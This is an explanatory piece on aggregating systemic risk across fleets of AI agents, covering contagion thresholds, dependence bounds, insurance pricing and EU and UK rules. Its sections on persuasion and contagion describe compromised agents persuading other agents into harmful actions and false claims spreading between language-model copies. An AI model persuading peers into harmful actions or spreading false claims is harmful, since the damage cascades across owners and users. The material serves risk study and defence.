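Whether a failure stays small depends mainly on *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Nagaraj and Lee study a large fleet of randomly connected agents, where a failure passes along each connection independently with the same probability. In this model, *k* is that probability multiplied by the average number of connections per agent.

If each agent has 10 contacts and a 5% chance of passing a failure to each one, *k* is 0.5. The first failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, those cause 0.25, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Outbreaks die out after a few agents, whether the fleet has 1,000 agents or a million.

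With the same 10 contacts and a 15% chance, *k* is 1.5. The average numbers of new failures are now 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on. In a large outbreak, the numbers keep growing until about a third of the fleet has failed. From then on, so many contacts have already failed that each failure causes fewer than one more on average. The share *S* of the fleet that fails in a large outbreak is the positive solution of

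*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*kS*</sup>.

The last term is the chance that an agent escapes because none of its failing contacts passes the failure on. For *k* = 1.5, *S* is 58%. A single first failure has the same 58% chance of starting a large outbreak, and otherwise the outbreak dies out early. In a fleet of 1,000, tripling the chance of transmission therefore raises the average number of failures per starting point from 2 to about 340.

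The average number of contacts per agent can understate the risk from a hub. If one coordinator exchanges messages with 100 agents that have no other contacts, the average agent has about two contacts. At a 15% chance of transmission, that average gives a *k* of 0.3, which suggests only small outbreaks. But if the coordinator fails, about 15 other agents fail with it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits an epidemic model to errors in teams of language models and finds the same pattern. Errors quickly reached most of the team when it was highly connected or relied on a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams.

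Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured the first step of such an outbreak with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. They started one copy with a false claim and counted how many of its contacts adopted it in 36 invented tasks. A third of the contacts did, regardless of how many there were, so the average number that adopted the claim rose from 0.67 with two contacts to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

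On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim keep spreading. With two contacts each, 20% of the other agents adopted it, and with four or five, 33% did. So a value above one did not mean that most agents adopted the claim, and the threshold is sharp only in large fleets. With five contacts, the first copy goes to every other agent at once, which leaves no new agents to reach.

Removing connections can make agents less accurate, because they also use their contacts to correct mistakes. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and then take a majority vote with their neighbours. If their errors are independent, each agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Suppose a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If agents adopt a third of the claims they receive, *k* is 0.64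 with 16 neighbours and reaches 1 with 25. Having 16 to 24 neighbours therefore gives at least 90% accuracy and keeps *k* below 1. If agents adopt two thirds of the claims, *k* is 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no number of neighbours achieves both. Language models often make the same mistakes, so real agents would probably need more than 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time, and possibly no number would be enough.

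The danger of extra connections also depends on how the agents use them. If each agent sends a fixed number of messages and divides them among its contacts, adding contacts reduces the messages per connection but leaves *k* unchanged.

### Segments, persuasion and deference

An owner can limit outbreaks by splitting the fleet into isolated segments. Nagaraj and Lee show that with *m* equal segments, an outbreak from one starting point reaches at most *S*/*m* of a large fleet. When *k* is 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided fleet, 10% of a fleet with eight segments, and 5% of one with 16. But the limit applies to each starting point separately, so an attacker who compromises one agent in every segment can still reach 80% of the fleet.

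Failures can also spread between segments if the owner separates only the technical connections, such as shared passwords and tools. A compromised agent may persuade another to do something harmful that the second agent has permission to do. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical connections contribute 0.8 to *k* and persuasion adds 0.4. Someone who audited only the technical connections would conclude that the fleet was safe, but the total of 1.2 allows an outbreak to reach 31% of it. If persuasion alone contributes more than 1, separating the technical connections can't prevent large outbreaks.

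This example assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the threshold applies to each route separately, and the fleet stays below it. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents can usually use both routes in a shared workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read.

Agents can also affect each other by deferring to what the others do, even when no fault spreads between them. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, every agent has its own model and its own independent losses, which average 0.15 units. In normal conditions, each agent also takes on 10% of the others' average loss. In stressful periods, which make up 3% of the total, this share rises to 60%, and the average loss per agent across the fleet rises from 0.17 to 0.375. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of periods is 0.29 per agent, compared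 with an overall average of 0.17, and adding agents does not reduce it.

It helps to divide this fleet's agents into groups that interact only among themselves and face stress at different times. With 16 such groups, the gap between the expected shortfall and the average shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02, although a market-wide crisis would put all the groups under stress at once. Buying different models would not help, because the agents already use different ones.

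Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took the place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, so the models may normally defer little. But models told to maximise profit followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, which suggests that an operator's instructions can change how strongly agents influence each other.

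### Failure rates in isolation and in the fleet

Ratings from isolated tests give the wrong expected total when agents defer to one another, and contagion has the same effect. Suppose assessors have correctly found that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance per month of failing when it works alone. In the fleet, an agent can fail by itself or because a failure reaches it from another agent. If *g* is the chance of failing alone, the chance *x* of failing in a large fleet satisfies

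*x* = 1 − (1 − *g*)e<sup>−*kx*</sup>.

Nagaraj and Lee use this standard formula from epidemiology for the spread of exposure to a shock. The table applies it to agents with 10 contacts each.

| Chance that a failure passes to a given contact | *k* | Chance that an agent fails in the fleet | Expected failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2% | 20 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 4.5% | 45 |
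| 15% | 1.5 | 59% | 590 |

The ratings add up to ten failures a month in every row, because testing agents in isolation leaves out the failures they pass to each other.

Above the threshold, making the agents more reliable does little to reduce failures. At a 15% chance of transmission, halving every agent's own failure rate would reduce the expected number of failures by less than a tenth. Cutting the chance of transmission to 5% would reduce the expected number from 590 to 20.

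A more plausible danger is a fleet in which first failures are very rare, since no owner would keep running one that lost 590 agents every month. If each agent has a 0.001% chance per month of failing alone, the ratings add up to 0.01 failures a month, and some agent fails by itself in about one month out of 100. With *k* at 1.5, 58% of those first failures start an outbreak that takes down about 580 agents. That happens about once every 14 years and brings the true average to 3.4 failures a month, about 340 times the sum of the ratings. The owner could probably run the fleet for several years without seeing an outbreak.

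Contact with other agents can also make failures less likely. In Niu and colleagues' voting example, an agent working alone is wrong 35% of the time, but only 10% of the time after voting with 16 neighbours whose errors are independent. Adding up the isolated error rates would therefore overstate the expected number of errors by a factor of 3.5. The sum is too high when agents correct more of each other's mistakes than they pass on, and too low when they correct fewer, so an owner has to test the agents together to find out which applies.

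An agent's risk also changes once others have failed. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates this change for control systems, such as teams of robots that agree on a meeting time through delayed and noisy messages. It measures how far each remaining robot is likely to stray from the agreed time in its worst cases, given which robots have already done so. If the robots communicate along a line, the added risk fades with distance from the failed robot. If every robot communicates with every other, the remaining robots all face the same risk, whichever one failed. The method can also update the risks quickly each time another robot fails.

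These robots follow known linear equations, and nobody has comparable equations for language models, so the results do not carry over directly. But an owner of AI agents also needs to revise the ratings during an incident. If a failed agent has a 15% chance of passing its failure to each contact, an agent rated at a 1% chance of failing has about a 16% chance once one of its contacts has failed, before counting failures that reach it through longer chains of agents.

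## Why no accepted aggregate rating exists

Every method of combining agents' risks needs at least one number that the agents' own ratings do not contain, such as a latent correlation, the probability of a fault in a shared model, or the chance that a failure passes from one agent to another. There is no agreed way to choose these numbers. In the running example, two assessors can both accept the 1% rating for all 1,000 agents and, without contradicting it, one can put the average loss in the worst 1% of months at 10 units and the other at 1,000.

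### What the ratings leave open

Suppose ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The chance that all ten fail in the same month is at most 1%, because they cannot all fail together more often than any one of them fails. It can also be zero, for example if each agent fails in a different 1% of months. If the failures are independent, the chance is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>.

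The limits of 0 and 1% are examples of the Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For agents with failure probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the chance that all of them fail is at least

*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub> − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative,

and at most the smallest of the probabilities. The lower limit is above zero only when agents fail so often that their failures have to overlap. For example, two agents that each fail in 60% of months must fail together in at least 20%.

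The chance that at least one of the ten agents fails is between 1% and 10%, depending on how their failures are correlated, and is 9.6% if they are independent. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for an owner who worries about any failure, but it can greatly understate the risk for an owner who worries about losing all ten agents.

Researchers in finance call this problem dependence uncertainty. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) describes it as knowing the distribution of each loss but knowing only partly, or not at all, how the losses depend on each other. Any extra fact about the dependence can narrow the range. In the table, each row after the first adds one fact to the 1% ratings.

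| What else the assessor knows | Chance that all ten agents fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1% |
| Every pair has a failure correlation of 0.1 | 0 to 0.109% |
| Five agents use one model, five use another, and the two groups fail independently | 0 to 0.01% |
| All ten agents fail independently | 10<sup>−20</sup> |

If each agent fails in 1% of months and the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, both fail together in 0.109% of months, so all ten fail together in at most 0.109% of months. If the ten agents are split into two independent groups, that upper limit falls to 0.01% (1% of 1%).

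*Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) shows that knowing one risk is never larger than another can greatly improve the bounds on their combined risk. For yes-or-no failures, this means one agent fails only if the other does, perhaps because it merely repeats the other's output. The probability that both fail is then exactly the lower of their two failure probabilities.

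*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) calculates such ranges for 100 loans that either default or don't, first from the default probability alone and then with the correlation as well. For the 1,000 agents in the running example, if only the 1% ratings are known, the expected shortfall could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units. It is 10 if exactly ten agents fail every month and 1,000 for the lockstep fleet. If we also know that every pair of agents has a failure correlation of 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 110 and 324.

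The paper also compares one model's result with the limits, which is a useful check on any fleet model. The mixed and bad-month fleets have expected shortfalls of 117 and 126, both near the bottom of the range. An assessor who chose either model would be making one of the mildest assumptions that the correlation allows.

The ratings alone do rule out some totals. If the harm in a month is the square of the number of failures, its average must be between 100 and 10,000 units, however the failures depend on each other, so the sum of the ratings, 10 units, is too low.

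If losses vary in size, the limits on value at risk have simple formulas only in special cases. Analysts can approximate them with the rearrangement algorithm, which *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) refines. The algorithm lists each agent's losses from its own worst 1% of months in a column. It then reorders the losses within each column until the row totals are as equal as possible. The smallest row total approximates the highest possible value at risk.

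Suppose two agents each lose $1 million, $2 million or $3 million in their worst months, with equal probability. If their largest losses coincide and their smallest do too, the combined losses are $2 million, $4 million and $6 million. The value at risk is the smallest of these, $2 million, which equals the sum of the two agents' individual values at risk. If each agent's largest loss coincides with the other's smallest, every combined loss is $4 million. The value at risk is therefore highest, at twice the sum, when the agents' largest losses do not coincide.

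### Too few joint failures to learn from

An owner could narrow the range by measuring how often agents fail together, but that takes a long time when joint failures are rare. The mixed fleet loses all its agents in one month out of 1,000, so its owner would have an 89% chance of seeing no such month in ten years. To show with 95% confidence that the monthly chance of losing every agent is below 0.1%, the owner would need about 250 years of records with no such month.

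Adding agents does not shorten the wait for data on shared conditions, because a month with 1,000 agents provides 1,000 observations of single agents but only one of the conditions they shared. Correlation also makes the single-agent rating less certain. If the monthly failure rate is 1%, two years of records on 1,000 independent agents give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. With a failure correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.65 points, or roughly two-thirds of the rate itself.

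The agents also change long before such records build up. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards. In a year at that pace, the tasks become about eight times as long. A customer's risk can also change considerably between the start of a policy and its renewal.

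The paper's history of nuclear insurance gives some reason for optimism. Insurers in the 1970s had very little data, yet they estimated that serious incidents would occur about once every 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated once every 20,000. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants. But they were estimating how often a reactor has an accident, which corresponds to rating a single agent, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

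Insurers can test the current version of an agent instead of waiting for claims, and the paper recommends pricing policies partly on such tests. These tests help rate a single agent, but they help estimate the correlation between agents' failures only if insurers give many customers' agents the same tasks and faults and compare the results.

### Nobody sees the whole fleet

Even a perfect statistical method would need records from the whole fleet, and these are scattered among companies. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided along the AI supply chain. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms that use the agents know their own tasks best but may never hear about weaknesses developers have found. Commercial confidentiality keeps companies from sharing some of this knowledge.

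Suppose the 1,000 agents belong to 25 companies with 40 agents each, all running on one model. Each company can prepare for a day without its own 40 agents, but it can't tell from its own records that the other 960 would stop on the same day, or that all 25 companies plan to call the same repair firm. The model provider knows that all 25 are customers, but not what an hour without the agents costs them.

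Even counting the agents on the open internet can be hard. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. They also point out that no platform operator mediates between agents in such open settings, so nobody can monitor the whole population. Companies that discover incidents internally usually do not share them.

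Insurers have the same difficulty. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper lists several basic counts that nobody tracks systematically:

- the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three model providers;
- the share that rely on the same two or three cloud companies;
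- the share that use the same tools and data sources;
- which agents interact with each other, and how much.

Model providers could supply part of this information, because they can see which model version a customer uses, which tools its agents call and how often those agents take high-impact actions. The paper proposes that providers share this data with insurers. Each provider would still see only its own customers, so someone would have to combine the data, and dependencies between models would still be hidden.

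### No common unit, and reasons to prefer a low total

Suppose one fleet causes an expected $2 million of losses a year and wrongly denies benefits to 100 people, while another causes $5 million of losses and wrongly denies benefits to 20. The first fleet is worse only if a wrongful denial counts as more than $37,500 of losses. Data on the agents cannot settle what dollar value a wrongful denial should have.

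Hacker and colleagues find this problem in the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. They argue that large-scale discrimination, false statements about people and environmental damage may matter greatly to society without showing up clearly in market terms. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who describe what they call a convergence problem. Computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can each model a systemic risk legitimately but get incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to reconcile them.

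Financial incentives also affect which assumptions people choose. In simulations by Nagaraj and Lee, assuming that failures were independent left a fleet running on one model with a fifth of the reserves it needed. A company that wants to free up cash, or an insurer that wants to undercut a competitor, has a reason to make that assumption. Joint failures are rare, so years may pass before one shows that the assumption is wrong. A company that sells safety audits can have the opposite incentive, since it gains from a high estimate of total risk.

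Some firms may prefer not to collect the records of joint failures that an assessor would need. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against a firm, while minimal monitoring lets the firm plausibly claim ignorance.

### How insurers limit accumulation risk

Insurers currently avoid most of the problem by limiting what they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that they exclude certain losses, such as those from large outages at model providers, and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars. The paper calls these measures blunt but effective.

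Exclusions protect the insurer but leave customers with the loss. Exclusions can also be hard to apply when the problem is a faulty answer rather than an outage. The insurer then has to show that the base model was at fault rather than the customer's own software, for example by running the same prompts on the model alone. This test is possible only if the customer has kept detailed logs.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss on one policy, but a single event can trigger claims on many policies. An insurer with 500 policies, each with a $20 million limit, could owe up to $10 billion if one fault affected every customer. To control the total, it also has to know how many of its customers share a dependency.

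For risks that remain covered, the paper sketches a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments for system and sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

The accumulation loading is a multiplier for the risk that many customers suffer losses together. If the expected loss after the adjustments is $10,000, the loading is 1.3 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium would be about $14,400. The 1.3 is invented, because the paper gives no method for calculating the loading and describes it as the most uncertain part of the price.

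The paper calls for catastrophe scenarios that could support such a figure. Each would define an event, trace how its losses spread, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the loss that insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years. The insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have produced such scenarios for cyberattacks. A scenario can give a reasonable idea of a loss's size, but estimating its frequency as once in 250 years requires the same missing knowledge of rare joint failures.

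### Stress tests, supplier rules and the EU AI Act

Financial supervisors use scenarios too. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests for AI by the end of 2026. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that in April 2026 the central bank was already running simulations of "herding", in which AI agents respond to market stress in the same way and make a sell-off worse. The bank's Financial Policy Committee judged at the time that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise quickly.

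In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the bank was considering such a test. A month later, the bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how financial institutions respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. This covers the harm that AI could help attackers do, but testing for a mistake that many banks' own agents make at once would need a different scenario, closer to the herding simulations.

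Other rules deal with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) treats technology suppliers to financial firms as critical infrastructure. The UK's Critical Third Parties regime gives the authorities similar powers over the suppliers they designate. As of April 2026 the authorities had not used those powers, and a Treasury minister expected the first designations later that year. Such rules may make a fault at a supplier less likely, but they do not produce an estimate of its total cost to the firms that depend on that supplier.

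The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal rating of systemic risk, but it rates individual models. Hacker and colleagues break the Act's definition into three parts. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

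A code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Reach and compounding effects can make a risk more serious, so the number of agents built on a model is relevant. But none of the four risks is the simultaneous failure of many ordinary agents.

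The rules for systemic risk classify individual models, so they can leave out risky fleets. A hundred thousand agents in hospitals and banks could run on a modest model that the rules do not cover. Hacker and colleagues note that a model can lose its classification when more advanced ones appear, even if its risks and uses stay the same. Agents built on the older model would be as likely to fail together as before.

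The EU's Digital Services Act applies its systemic-risk rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use. A similar threshold for AI could be based on the number of agents or essential services that rely on a model. It would identify the largest shared dependencies without an estimate of how correlated the agents' failures are, although someone would first have to collect the counts.

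### Four stopgaps

Until better data exist, an owner, insurer or supervisor can choose among several partial methods. They fail in different ways.

| Method | Main assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | The single-agent ratings are accurate | Too high, unless the agents' worst months coincide |
| Loading for shared exposure | Someone can judge how much risk the sharing adds | Either way, and too low for concentrated fleets if everyone pays the same rate |
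| Cap on reliance on one provider | Providers fail separately | Too low, if the owner treats the cap as the largest possible loss |
| Scenario test | The list of scenarios includes the events that matter | Too low for events that are missing, and sometimes too high for the rest |

The worst-case bound on expected shortfall is the sum of the agents' individual figures, which is 1,000 units in the running example. This bound can be too low if the agents' risk ratings are too low. For example, if tests in isolation give each agent a 0.1% chance of failing but contagion raises it to 0.2%, the bound is 100 units when it should be 200. The bound also covers only losses that are proportional to the number of failures.

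A loading is cheaper, but it may not raise the money in time. Suppose an insurer covers the lockstep fleet and charges 30% more than its expected loss, or 13 units a month. If it starts without reserves, it needs 77 months to collect the 1,000 units that one bad month costs, and there is a 53% chance that the bad month comes sooner. The insurer therefore also needs capital or reinsurance, and the amount of capital again depends on the joint distribution.

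A cap on each provider's share of agents works only if it is lower than the loss the system can survive. Suppose a payment system uses 1,000 agents and breaks down if it loses 300 or more. Providers fail independently, each in 1% of months, and take all their agents down with them. If all the agents are on one provider, the system breaks down in 1% of months. A 40% cap might lead the owner to split the agents 400, 400 and 200. The failure of either larger provider would then break the system, raising the figure to about 2%. If the system could survive any loss below 500 agents, the same split would lower the figure to about 0.03%, because at least two providers would have to fail in the same month.

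Capping the share of agents that each company can place with one provider also does little to protect a whole market. If every bank places 40% of its agents with the same provider, each bank complies with the cap, but a fault at that provider disables 40% of the agents at every bank on the same day. A supervisor could set a market-wide cap, but it would need to know the providers' market shares and decide which firms must switch. Hidden dependencies between providers would weaken either kind of cap.

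Scenario tests don't require an estimate of correlation. A company can disconnect its base model for an hour and see which services stop. It can also deliberately introduce faults into a system, which engineers call chaos testing. For a group of agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests corrupting one agent's output and checking whether the others contain the error or spread it. Such tests can reveal dependencies missing from the company's records. But they don't show how likely an event is, so the company can't use them alone to decide whether to spend its budget on protecting against a $50 million outage or a $200 million attack.

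A bound and a set of scenarios are more informative together than alone. If the worst scenario costs 300 units and the bound is 1,000, the owner has a rough range for the reserve and knows that the gap comes from events nobody has described or from a conservative bound. More work on scenarios or on the dependency graph can narrow the gap.

### One number or several

The strongest practical reason for a single number is that many decisions produce one. An insurer has to quote a premium, and a bank has to set aside a specific amount in reserve. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions that weigh risks against costs and benefits. They suggest that developers model the risks of advanced AI, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with preset thresholds, which are of little use without a figure to compare.

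A company that holds reserves for each agent separately, without calculating a total, is still assuming something about how the agents fail together, even if nobody wrote it down. If the company states that assumption, an auditor can challenge it and later events can provide evidence against it.

However, a single number can make very different fleets look alike. A rating based on expected shortfall would rank the mixed fleet as slightly less risky than the bad-month fleet. But for a hospital that can cope with losing 200 agents but not 1,000, the mixed fleet is more dangerous because it sometimes loses all its agents at once. Investors in mortgage securities made a similar mistake when they relied on ratings that did not show which securities would fail together.

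A universal rating would also need a common unit, which does not exist. If owners had to keep the rating below a threshold, they could often do so more easily by revising the assumed correlation than by changing the fleet.

These objections rule out one universal rating, but not a number with a narrow purpose. A reserve for financial losses can be a single figure if it comes with a stated measure, time period and assumption about dependence between failures, and preferably with the range that other assumptions would give. Harms to health or rights need separate estimates.

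Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed safety requirements. For a fleet of agents, one such requirement could be that a fault in any single model, cloud region or tool must not stop all payments. An engineer can test that rule by disconnecting each known dependency in turn, without knowing how often any of them will fail.
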